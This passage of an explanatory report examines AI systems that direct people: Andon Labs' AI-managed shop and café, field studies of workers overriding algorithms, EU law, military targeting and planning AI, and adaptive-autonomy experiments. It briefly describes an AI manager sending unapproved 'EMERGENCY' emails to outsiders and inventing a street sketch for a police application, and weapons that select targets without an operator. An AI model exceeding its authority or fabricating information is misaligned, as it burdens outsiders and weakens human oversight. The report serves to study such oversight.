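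Staff reactions to Luna have varied. One employee told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He cared more about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Most people surveyed about AI bosses have never had one, but a few employees of one shop are too small a group to correct the survey results.

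### Ordering for a kitchen it had never seen

According to WTOP, Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It sends the baristas instructions on Slack, often outside their working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

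The lab's own post on the café, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, describes Mona's food orders. In the first week it bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame.

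Mona's mistake with the eggs seems to have come from missing information. Its next proposal, to use the oven, looks more like poor judgement. The baristas had already told Mona that there was no stove, and the proposal failed because Mona misjudged what the oven would do to an egg. The mistake with the tomatoes was a different kind of poor judgement, since Mona correctly identified spoilage as a problem but solved it in a way that ruined the sandwich. A clear statement of intent might have helped with the tomatoes, because "keep tomatoes from spoiling" and "serve good fresh sandwiches" lead to different orders.

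The baristas' corrections worked because they could answer Mona in plain language and didn't have to put eggs in the oven. But they could correct only how the eggs were used, because the eggs had already been bought. Requiring a barista to confirm any first-time order would have taken a minute and prevented most of the purchases that ended up on the shelf.

Mona also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It enclosed a sketch it had drawn without seeing the street, and the police sent the application back for revision. Mona had received no picture of the street, so it should have recognized that it lacked this information, and it could have asked a barista to photograph the pavement. Mona failed to ask for information it needed and made up a plausible substitute, whereas the machine pilot in the drone experiments rarely volunteered information its teammates needed.

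Willison objects that such mistakes take time from people who never agreed to be part of an experiment. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison thinks a human operator should approve messages and applications that affect outsiders. Mona would then have less authority over decisions where outsiders would bear the consequences of an error. Baristas can refuse a bad idea on the spot, but a supplier or a police officer has to deal with it first.

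### What two experiments by their own maker can show

Neither business looks like a commercial success. The shop had not made a profit by August, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying an SFGATE report in mid-September, described it as having no customers and losing money fast. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 within a few weeks of opening but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The café was still open in June, when Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) appeared.

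These results are weak evidence about AI managers in general. Many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs did not run a comparable boutique with a human manager. Some customers come out of curiosity about the AI manager. The workers are Andon Labs employees with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026), so they have less to fear from a bad decision by Luna than a courier has from an app.

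Andon Labs also stands to gain from the story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for the company. Andon Labs sells evaluations of AI agents, and either a startling success or a funny failure brings it attention. It chooses which conversations to publish, and most of the press coverage retells the same few posts and interviews. But the lab also published details that weaken its headline, including the reminder and the leading question.

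The cases show that certain failures happen. An AI agent can write a rule and then lose it, and its being offline can keep a shop's staff from selling a mug. One clear instance of a failure is enough reason for a designer to plan for it. We would need to study many more shops to learn how often such failures happen and whether a human manager would have fewer.

An earlier shop experiment hints that better records may help with lost memory and missing facts sooner than with people who deliberately mislead an agent. Andon Labs helped Anthropic run a small shop in its lunchroom through an agent called Claudius, which staff talked into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that in a second phase, with a stronger model, a customer database and inventory tools, revenue improved and the weeks of losses largely disappeared. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts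 and impostors.

### When overriding software pays

Much simpler software has been directing people at work for years, and researchers have measured what happens when workers disobey it. The most direct test is Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020). In an experiment at a car parts retailer, the researchers varied whether merchants, the staff who decide what to stock, could overrule a data-driven tool's recommendations, and compared the resulting profits.

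The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent on average, but raised it for products still in their growth stage. New products have a short sales history, so the tool had little data to use, while a merchant might know which cars were becoming popular or what mechanics had begun to ask for. For older products, the tool had years of sales data, and the merchants mostly made its decisions worse.

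This is the best field evidence for tying a machine's authority to the quality of its information. It also fits the two-crew model, in which orders do better when the coordinator's view of a street is good relative to the crew's. The retailer could apply the lesson in advance by having its tool count the months of sales data it has for each product. A coordinator could likewise count how many floods its map data covers. Neither count would reveal a coming surprise in a familiar case, such as a long-established part that suddenly stops selling because the manufacturer has recalled the car.

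Workers can also have local knowledge about a task that the software has handled millions of times. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), by Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues, studied packers at Alibaba's warehouses. The packers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. They departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which increased packing time overall.

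Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers override the algorithm. Sometimes the packer found a better solution by using information the algorithm lacked, such as that a soft item would fold. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too difficult or tedious, so the packer used a larger box. Both look the same in a log of overrides, but the first is a reason to trust the packer's judgement, while the second is a reason to write easier instructions.

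The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. This shows that software can give better orders when its designers learn from the cases where workers disobey it. The experiment didn't compare workers who could override the algorithm with workers who couldn't, so it doesn't measure the value of the right to override.

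A flood coordinator could learn in the same way that crews can seldom land at a particular jetty, and stop sending them there. But a model may predict when crews will depart from instructions without capturing their reasons. If crews avoid a jetty because they are tired and it is far away, adapting to their habits could leave the people near it waiting.

Other studies also mostly find that routine overrides do harm. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li looked at 15 firms that gave managers test scores for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department, where algorithms predicted which places most needed a visit. The predictions were clearly better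 than the existing practice, but decisions did not improve, because inspectors used their authority to choose differently. They did so partly to serve the department's other aims, so an override can be sensible by a standard that the software doesn't measure.

People also differ greatly in how well they judge when to override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated how well American judges did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better, and the evidence suggests they made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked. This supports recording how each team member's departures from the plan turn out, and giving more latitude to those whose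 departures turn out well.

The size of a change can be informative too. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust the software's predictions. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, and small ones often damaged it. Someone might make a large change after learning that a big customer is closing a factory, but trim a few per cent only because they feel uneasy. Similarly, a crew that rejects a landing place because the bridge is gone is more likely to be right than one that shifts every departure by five minutes.

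All this evidence comes from steady work with plenty of past data, where software should do well. It also reports averages, which can hide the rare cases that justify letting people override the software. Suppose people override a plan 100 times in a year. In 95 cases they are wrong and lose £10 each time, and in 5 they have seen something the software could not represent and save £1,000 each time. The right to override is still worth £4,050 a year. For boat crews, the rare cases involve lives. How often people were right matters less than how much each override gained or lost, and a study needs to cover many years to catch the rare cases.

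Believing that a machine is in charge also affects how people work. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues had half the workers at an Alibaba warehouse collect their picking lists from a machine and the other half from a person. The same rule distributed the lists in both groups. Those who used the machine thought the process was fairer and picked about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. The spacecraft teams who thought their teammate was an AI, however, did worse than all-human teams. Pickers work mostly alone from a list, so a machine that seems impartial can help them without coordinating with them from moment to moment.

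### What European law requires

The EU now has two laws that deal specifically with software that manages people. The Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. A directive takes effect mainly through national statutes, so a courier's rights may still be incomplete in a country that missed the deadline. The AI Act applies directly, but in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

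| | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery companies | Companies that supply high-risk systems and organisations that use them |
| Which task assignment it covers | Any automated assignment that significantly affects workers, including systems that only support a human decision | Systems meant to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits |
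| What workers must learn | Which kinds of decision the system takes or supports, and the main factors behind them | That they will be subject to a high-risk system, before the employer starts to use it |
| Human oversight | Trained staff with authority to override, and an evaluation of the system's effects at least every two years | Trained staff with authority to oversee, and a design that lets them disregard, override or stop the system |
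| Ending someone's work | A human must decide | No separate ban on automated dismissal |
| Explanation | For any decision the system takes or supports, with written reasons for the most serious ones | For decisions with significant adverse effects on a person |

Under the directive, a platform may still let software assign every delivery, but a human must make the decision to suspend or close an account, end a contract or take a similarly harmful step. Workers can ask for a review of an important decision, and the platform must normally answer within two weeks. That can help a courier who has lost an account, but it comes too late for one facing a flooded underpass with an order to ride through it. The directive also forbids platforms from using these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

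Under the AI Act, whether software that assigns work falls in the employment category depends partly on the basis for the assignment. Software that gives a helmsman more latitude because his past departures from plan turned out well is included, since it relies on his individual behaviour, while software that sends the nearest free boat may not be. The flood coordinator would probably count as high-risk anyway, because the Act separately lists systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among them.

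Mona's café is almost certainly not a digital labour platform, since its baristas serve customers across a counter. But EU data protection law already covers the baristas' personal data and restricts when software alone can make decisions that seriously affect them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that law to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions was hardly more than symbolic. At Andon Market, people started the review and supplied some of the facts, so their role was clearly more than symbolic. In an office that approves hundreds of recommendations a week, human involvement could easily become symbolic. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general.

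Both new laws let a human supervisor override the machine, but that power is not much help to a supervisor who has less information than the machine. Neither law requires a system to give fewer orders when its information becomes old or incomplete, and neither gives the worker on the spot a general right to refuse an assignment. A 1989 EU directive on health and safety comes closer to covering the boat crew's situation. Employers may not penalise workers for leaving a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable, and this protection applies whether a person or a machine told them to stay.

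## AI in military headquarters

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so armies largely write their own rules for AI in command.

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data on one screen and helps staffs find and choose targets. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users, up to the President. He said it had helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February. Maven began in 2017 as a narrower project to help analysts who spent 16-hour days searching drone video for small anomalies.

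### What the software may decide

The US military now uses language models alongside Maven. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude among the tools that reportedly identified and prioritised targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to the workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed" could mean anything from summarising reports to ranking targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people make the final targeting decisions.

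Some weapons have more authority than that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators picked the final targets, but the drones could correct their course and detonate by themselves after losing the signal. Both designs give the machine authority because the link to the people in charge may fail, which is also why crew B had to choose its own landing place.

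| What the software does | Example | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Flags things in incoming data | Early Maven, searching drone video | The analyst |
| Drafts plans | Tools in the US Air Force's planning trials | The planning staff |
| Proposes and ranks targets | Maven in the Iran campaign | Officers, according to Central Command |
| Selects and attacks a target | Russia's V2U drone, as reported | Nobody, once it is in the air |
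| Tells soldiers where to go and what to do | No publicly documented case | |

Military AI therefore mostly sits on the lower two rungs of the ladder of authority when it deals with people. China may be different, but little public information is available. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, report that Chinese doctrine calls for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI helps create a common picture of the battlefield and speed up decisions. This is an ambition, and it doesn't show whether any Chinese unit takes orders from software.

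American policy is pushing towards more military use of AI. Stanley told Congress that his office and US European Command were developing an "agentic" headquarters project to automate processes and improve decisions. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the President directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance on setting it up followed two months later.

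### A rule written for weapons

The main American rule on autonomy, the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (January 2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

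The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a US government paper from 2018 that called "appropriate" "a flexible term". Flexibility makes sense when a ship's defences have seconds to stop a missile and a headquarters has days to study a building. But it also means a commander can't tell from the directive how much checking is enough.

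The rule leaves out autonomous systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, it does not cover a program that only drafts plans or proposes targets, even if officers approve nearly everything it suggests. Just Security considers it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. The June order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review the directive. That period ended in September, and the 2023 version still appears to be in force.

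Several senators proposed further rules in May and June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous AI outputs. Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained operators. According to Just Security, the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, although a review without these offers no protection.

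### Planning against the clock

The US Air Force has published results from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of short trials in Las Vegas that bring together software developers and serving military personnel. The first took place in April 2025 and lasted two weeks, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

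In the second trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that, after two weeks of development, the software was about as accurate as people. In one case 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid, and one change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent.

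The third trial, in September 2025, tested AI tools from six companies against personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Both had to plan responses to problems such as an airstrike, a damaged home base, a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

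The comparison behind these figures favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial. Most of the human participants had trained for air operations, and he deliberately gave them problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked under artificial stress with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The Air Force also compared the best of six tools with the human participants as a group, and did not publish the other five tools' scores alongside that result.

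Preparation also helped the winning tool. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The people forgot or misremembered much of what they had read. A program that looked up figures on request might have closed much of the gap between the people and the tool without making any decisions.

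In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude described another experiment, in which an algorithm produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the algorithm's plans were workable, and the faults could be subtle. For example, a plan might rely on a type of sensor that the weather ruled out. A planner with enough time would probably catch such a fault, but might miss it when choosing from ten plans in a minute.

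The number of options makes checking harder still. If a program produces 6,000 options in an hour and 97 per cent are sound, 180 are not. Reading all 6,000 at one minute each would take a reviewer 100 hours. In practice the software would have to rank the options and show staff a few, so it would largely determine what they considered, even though they kept the right to choose. The Air Force could measure this influence by planting a flawed plan near the top of the list and recording how often staff pick it.

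The published accounts of DASH describe no deliberate attempt to make the information false, late or incomplete. The software succeeded with Ohlund's unfamiliar problems, which counts against any claim that AI can plan only for situations it has seen before. But the briefing was accurate and contained everything needed to solve them.

The next trial would be far more informative if the organisers changed one fact. They could give both sides the wrong range for a jammer, or announce halfway through that a runway listed in the spreadsheet has a crater. They could then record who notices, how long it takes and whether the software's confidence drops. There is still time to run such tests, because none of the six tools was ready for operational use and producing options is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of turning a problem into an executable plan.

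### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said it killed 168 children and 14 teachers, and other counts are somewhat lower. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the early findings, who said the likely cause was outdated information about a nearby naval base.

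CNN later reported that the military's databases had contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to the report, as carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. These details come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when Just Security reviewed the case in the summer.

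AI's role in the strike is unknown. Common Dreams reports that Democratic lawmakers, led by Sara Jacobs, asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. No public answer has settled either question. Even the leaders of the House defence committees didn't know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Minab is therefore not proof that an AI picked the wrong building. The cause may have been a database error that would have happened without AI.

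The case is still relevant to situations where people must check information quickly. Old data should be easier to recognize than other degraded information because its age can be checked, and here somebody had marked the data as old. The warning reached people with the authority to stop, but they went ahead. Gillibrand's proposal to send doubtful outputs to a person would not have helped if that person was in a hurry. A stronger rule would remove the target from the list until somebody had looked at a recent image of it.

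The speed of the software may not explain the strike on the school. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once, and planners may have studied some of the targets for years, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular building. Because a school does not move, analysts could also have checked the site in the weeks before the war, when they had more time.

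Stanley said that the campaign had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. A headquarters can use the time that faster tools save to check each target again or to strike more targets, and the reported figures suggest that this one struck more. His statement gives numbers for targets, users and speed, but none for mistaken strikes, so Congress could not learn from it how accuracy had changed.

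Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists the witnesses for what appears to be the same hearing. They include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, but nobody from the commands that ran the strikes. Marijan similarly argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that human judgment risks becoming a procedure rather than a time for reflection.

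Reports about Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify people as targets, give the concern some support. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, repeats a report that commanders sometimes had 20 seconds to decide on a target, and Just Security notes reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations like human decisions. Twenty seconds is hardly enough time to question a recommendation. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that a person takes part in every US strike. He may well be right, but critics question how much that person can find out in the time available.

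### Can a machine command?

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predicted in 2023 that machines would direct teams of soldiers. Officers often picture human-machine teams as centaurs, in which a human head controls a strong animal body. Sparrow and Henschke instead expected minotaurs, with a machine as the head and people as the body. They expected people to keep the physical work because software was improving at analysis and planning much faster than robots were improving at physical tasks such as climbing stairs. If teams under machine direction lost fewer soldiers, armies might have a moral reason to use them.

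The planning trials support the first half of that prediction, because some software can now plan faster than a staff, and at least as well, when the problem is prepared in advance. But a machine in charge would depend on its soldiers' reports, as the flood coordinator depends on its crews, so an army that used soldiers only to carry out orders would lose much of its information.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022. They describe AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from the information available. Decisions also need good data and judgment (deciding what matters and how much), so both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to help most where data is plentiful and aims are clear, as in routine logistics, and least in command, where an enemy corrupts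 the data and people disagree about the aims.

Their point about data has held up well. The best DASH tool won after its makers cleaned its inputs, and the strike on Minab apparently resulted from a bad database entry. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven recognised tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, while analysts recognised them 84 per cent of the time. Newer vision models do much better, but no model can recognise from an old photograph that a building has since become a school.

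The argument about judgment needs more revision, because current language models can do much more than fill in a missing value. They can read a paragraph of intent, weigh one aim against another and explain the choice. The tools in the third DASH trial received the commander's intent along with the data. A person must still decide whose aims count and answer for the result, but that is the job of the official above the coordinator, and it doesn't require a person to make each decision below.

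Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command depends on abductive reasoning, which is working out the best explanation of a puzzling fact. They say machine learning cannot do this because it generalises from past examples. They also object that war lacks the fixed rules of the board games and video games in which AI has beaten people. Their objection about games still holds, as some Go programs showed by losing to an unusual encirclement. Their claim about abductive reasoning no longer holds as a general claim. A current model told that a crew has gone silent near an old bridge can easily suggest that the bridge has collapsed, though it may suggest only a broken radio unless someone asks for other explanations.

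James Johnson starts from American fighter pilot John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, using experience, culture and purpose. Johnson holds that AI can't reliably take over this step in the confusion of war, so wider use of AI makes people more important. He also warns that limiting AI to small tactical decisions would not contain its effects, because those decisions can have strategic consequences. Minab illustrates that warning even if no AI was involved, since a strike on a single building became an international issue. It also shows that people can orient badly, so leaving that step to a human doesn't guarantee that it will be done well.

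A program's ability in one task is a poor guide to its ability in another. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Newer models have since appeared, but an officer who has seen such a system plan a river crossing perfectly should still test it on hospital evacuations before trusting it to plan one.

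### More initiative, or less

Jensen and Kwon believe that AI will strengthen mission command. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose software suggests where to place each platoon, based on terrain, readiness and past cases. Platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give their own orders. Software could also filter thousands of reports and give a lieutenant the three that affect her hill. She would then have a better idea of what other units are doing and could still act on her own initiative.

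The same data can also move decisions up the chain of command. Stanley praises Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that runs from the forward operator to the President. A president who can see a platoon's position can ask why it has stopped, and everyone in between will anticipate the question. Some officers already complain of this kind of interference.

Hardware offers a partial safeguard. Stanley also described plans for small data centres that units could carry into the field and run without a connection. A company with its own AI could continue to plan after losing contact with headquarters, if its commanders' orders allowed it. Armies could check whether control is becoming more or less centralised by using Maven's records to count how often a senior headquarters changes a subordinate's decision, before and after a unit gets access to Maven.

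### Stating intent to something faster than its commander

Lacey thinks the argument over human control will soon be out of date. He expects AI to run the decisive early battles of any major war after 2030, and predicts that a country will lose if it insists on having people approve each action ("in the loop") or supervise with the power to intervene ("on the loop"). Officers would instead shape the fighting beforehand, by understanding war well enough to tell the machines what to achieve. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest.

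Lacey is probably right that some fights will be too fast for people. A person can't approve each shot against a swarm of incoming drones. But his rule is too broad, because speed helps only a side that has identified its targets correctly, and many decisions in war can wait. Spending another hour deciding whether to strike a fixed building would rarely lose a campaign. Lacey also assumes that advanced systems stay aligned with their makers' aims, but the risk that they won't is one of the main reasons to keep people able to stop them.

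Commanders would have to explain their intent much more fully before the battle than they ordinarily do now. A human subordinate who finds a statement of intent unclear can often ask about it or recall earlier conversations with the commander. If machines fight a whole engagement in minutes, nobody will clarify the intent during the fighting. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state a purpose, limits and preferences to a swarm, but only if the two shared points of reference, which the Army would collect from exercises and wargames. The software would report how likely the mission was to succeed.

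Before an operation, current models could also test the wording of the intent by applying it to thousands of imagined situations and reporting the few in which it was ambiguous. If the flood coordinator had done this, it might have asked an official whether a dry building with no road access counts as safe. The method would miss any situation that neither the model nor the official imagined.

Initiative also raises legal questions when a machine exercises it. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human lieutenant who hunted them down one by one would be exercising disciplined initiative, but a swarm that did the same might be selecting its own targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive. It is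 also unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible for the later ones.

Nichols agrees with Lacey that officers should command AI agents by intent, but wants commanders to own every authority and every risk. He has tried this with dozens of agents on computers in his basement, which he uses to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. His agents can work from a stated purpose while he is out of reach. But a bad purchase only costs him some money, and nobody is jamming his network or sending his agents false reports. He also proposes qualifying agents task by task and building trust by watching them while they are cut off, which would provide better evidence than his home setup.

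All three articles place a person above the machines. An AI that directs people would be in the middle, receiving an official's intent and assigning tasks to crews. Nichols mentions a British officer who suggested in 2020 that an army could promote a robot to corporal and put soldiers under it. A machine corporal could misread its lieutenant's intent, or understand it and give orders that the soldiers misread. A soldier who saw only the orders couldn't tell which had happened. If every soldier also received the lieutenant's own words, they could notice when an order no longer served the lieutenant's purpose.

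## Ways to shift authority as information gets worse

When a crew can see that an order no longer serves its purpose, they need to know whether they may depart from it. An organisation can fix the coordinator's authority in advance, let people raise or lower it during the work, or let the system change it by itself. It can also agree beforehand that certain events will change the coordinator's authority, such as a lost radio link or a map older than a set limit. Researchers have tested versions of each arrangement, usually with one person supervising a robot or a few drones. Because the machine in these experiments helps a person and doesn't direct a team, the results are better evidence about how changes in authority affect people than about how much authority a coordinator should have.

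### Fixed authority and authority that people adjust

With fixed authority, everyone knows who decides and nobody has to think about changing it. It fails when conditions change and someone else becomes better placed to decide. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had 12 volunteers steer a robot through part of a university building to look for stuffed toys representing disaster victims. The search took 366 seconds on average when only the person could drive, and 328 seconds when the person could press a button to hand the driving to navigation software or take it back. The volunteers also had to mark victims and hazards on a paper plan, and those were good times to let the software drive.

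Giving a machine too much fixed authority can cause worse harm than lost time. In an experiment with four simulated attack drones, software that acted unless its supervisor objected did best on several measures but also destroyed friendly targets more often.

Letting people adjust the machine's authority has wide support. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* and concluded that human-AI teams work best when people can change how much they delegate from one phase of a task to the next. The review did not grade the studies' quality. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment in which pilots could switch between four modes of controlling drones. The pilots also asked to be able to combine several modes within one task.

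This arrangement works only if someone notices the trouble, has time to switch and switches for a good reason. In a simulation Chiou and colleagues ran with 16 people, those who switched often in one session also switched often in another about seven months later, and how often they switched had no clear relation to how well they did. Some of the switching probably came from habit or a liking for control. Crew B also couldn't lower the coordinator's authority by radio once the radio had failed.

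### Authority that the system changes

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested software that stepped in when a person was struggling. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions, and also had to notice when an icon on the map moved. Halfway through, the software took over identifying the drone's targets if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. In a second condition it took over at the same moment regardless of the score, and in a third it never took over.

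In the second half of the missions, people noticed 22.6 per cent of the moves when they had no help, 42.9 per cent when help always came and 57.8 per cent when help depended on their score. They also reported the lowest workload in the last case.

The score-based rule's advantage of 15 percentage points over constant help is hard to explain, because the rule switched the help on in 60 of 64 missions, making the two conditions almost the same. Even if people had noticed every move in the other four missions and none in the matching missions with constant help, that would account for only about 6 of those points. In a 2013 drone simulation, a group whose automation changed with performance did about as well as a group whose automation changed with the time elapsed. The evidence that it helps to have a machine take over part of the work is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using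 a clever rule to decide when it should.

The rule also responded to the person's lapses. An AI coordinator with a bad map instead needs a rule that reduces its authority when it is doing badly.

Chiou and colleagues built a program that could switch control of a robot between a person and the navigation software in either direction. It calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal and switched control if the actual speed fell too far below that. An early version with a simple threshold switched so often that it was useless, so the researchers replaced it with one that also avoided switching while the robot was reversing.

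| Who could switch drivers | Simulated robot, average time | Real robot, average time | Real robot, switches per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the person drove | Not compared | 366 s | None |
| The person | 419 s | 328 s | 9.1 |
| The program | 392 s | Not tested | Not tested |
| Either | 374 s | 350 s | 15.1 |

In the simulation, letting both the person and the program switch who was driving looked best, but the same people had done the person-only version seven months earlier and may have improved with practice. With the real robot, sharing this power was not reliably better than having the person drive throughout. Chiou and colleagues describe a "conflict for control" between the person and the program. Some volunteers drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The program had no information about this new goal and switched control to the software, and the volunteers took it back.

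The program also measured progress against a map that did not include unexpected obstacles. When an unmapped box blocked part of a doorway, volunteers slowed down to squeeze past, and the program counted this as poor driving. A flood coordinator with the same kind of rule would classify crew B, stopped at the missing bridge, as behind schedule and take more control. Any rule that judges people against the plan can give a coordinator more authority when the plan is wrong.

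Frequent changes are a burden even when nobody disputes them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports a test in which software revised the plan for a group of unmanned vehicles at three different rates. Rapid revision raised the supervisors' workload and made the whole system perform worse.

### Authority that changes on agreed events

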